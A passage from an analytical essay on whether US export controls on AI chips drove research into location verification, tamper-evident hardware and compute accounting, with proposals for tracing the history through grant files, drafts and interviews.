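The wording of the Chip Security Act is only weak evidence of whether the policy or the technique came first. The original bill demanded "location verification", a phrase that also appears in the title of the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, but computer scientists had already used it in 2016 for checking where websites' servers were. The bill's central term, "chip security mechanism", differs from the researchers' usual "hardware-enabled mechanism" and "on-chip governance". According to CSIS, the original bill's mechanisms might include export certificates,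 which are an older form of paperwork, as well as the newer technologies of server check-ins and software authentication.

The structure of the original bill is better evidence of borrowing. It would have required location checks first, then a study of ways to verify workloads and change what illegally obtained chips could do. CNAS had followed a similar order, starting with export enforcement and moving on to more ambitious uses. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* takes even more from the research, recommending location checks, metering, fixed sets and offline licences by name as conditions for easier exports. By June 2026, though, the Chip Security Act had moved back towards older methods, such as a company's periodic inventory, which is closer to the machine-tool printouts than to anything IAPS designed.

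For location checks, the evidence best fits the view that the controls led people to apply existing techniques to AI chips. Engineers had already solved most of the technical problem for cloud storage and rented computers, but detailed proposals for AI chips appeared only after the controls. The controls were not the only cause, since the connection was made by researchers who already cared about AI hardware, at a time when smuggling was becoming a public issue.

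### Tamper evidence and compute accounting

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists chip location, workload verification and anti-tamper hardware as separate problems, and the three also have separate histories.

The processors that banks use to guard cryptographic keys and the seals that nuclear inspectors use are much older than the AI chip controls. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues wanted similar protection for AI chips to keep data and models private. They noted that ordinary processors already had trusted execution environments, but makers of specialised AI chips would have to pay for new security work with every design. In one experiment they cite, training inside such an environment took about 5 per cent longer.

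Protecting valuable models and customers' data gave chipmakers a commercial reason to pay that cost. BIS's October 2023 question then gave researchers a specific design to work on, with a tamperproof key in every device. Demand for the stronger enclosures that would show or resist a physical attack seems to come mainly from treaties, which makes sense because tamper evidence depends on inspections. Export controls influenced this research, but it would probably have continued without them.

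Compute accounting is the clearest case of researchers having the idea first. Brundage and colleagues used the phrase in April 2020, when one of their concerns was that scientists had no standard way to report how much computation a project used. The data that compute accounting relies on is older than the phrase. According to Ansari, cloud providers already record chip-hours, power and network use to bill customers, improve their service and detect fraud.

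Its later growth owes more to rules on AI models than to rules on chips. O'Gara and colleagues connect it to the reporting thresholds in President Biden's 2023 order and the EU's AI Act, and suggest it could also help track environmental effects. Export controls became relevant when BIS asked about cloud providers in October 2023. Biden signed his order within two weeks of that request, so their effects on later work would be difficult to separate. The November 2026 remote-access rule now gives providers a reason to count the chips available to Chinese customers, but it does not require them to add up the calculations. Even if the United States repealed its chip controls, European developers would still need to know whether a model had passed 10^25 operations.

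### Grant files and first drafts

Dated grant applications would be better evidence of researchers' motives than published papers. A funder such as ARIA or the Future of Life Institute could release the applications it received for work on AI hardware from 2020 to 2025, including those it rejected, with the amounts and stated aims. Applications to work on location checks from before October 2022 would strengthen the case that researchers had the idea first. If there were none, and many arrived after the large smuggling stories of 2024, that would suggest the controls and the press coverage played a larger part in prompting the work.

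Staff records could also help by showing whether an organisation hired new people to work on smuggling or moved existing staff over from treaties. The distinction matters because the field is small and the same names recur. Onni Aarne co-wrote the IAPS report on location and papers on flexHEGs, and Tim Fist worked on estimates of smuggling and, with Reuel and colleagues, on the list of open problems.

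BIS could show where its 2023 question came from by releasing early drafts and a list of the people it consulted. The figures of 256 chips and 1 gigabyte a second should be easy to trace, because two people are unlikely to have chosen both independently. Congressional staff could release the first draft of the Chip Security Act and the briefings they received before May 2025. Nvidia's design documents for the H100 would show whether anyone at the company was considering export controls when designing the chip, which seems unlikely given the dates.

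Interviews with participants would fill some of the gaps, though people tend to remember their own ideas as earlier and more important than they were. An interviewer should ask for emails or drafts to support each date, and question researchers, officials and engineers separately before showing them one another's accounts.

The United States loosened its rules on H200 sales to China in December 2025 but kept Blackwell chips restricted, so smugglers and researchers both still had reason to continue. If Washington also lifted the controls on the newest chips, the effect on funding could provide another test. Funding for location checks should fall sharply if export policy sustained it, while funding for compute accounting should hold up much better.
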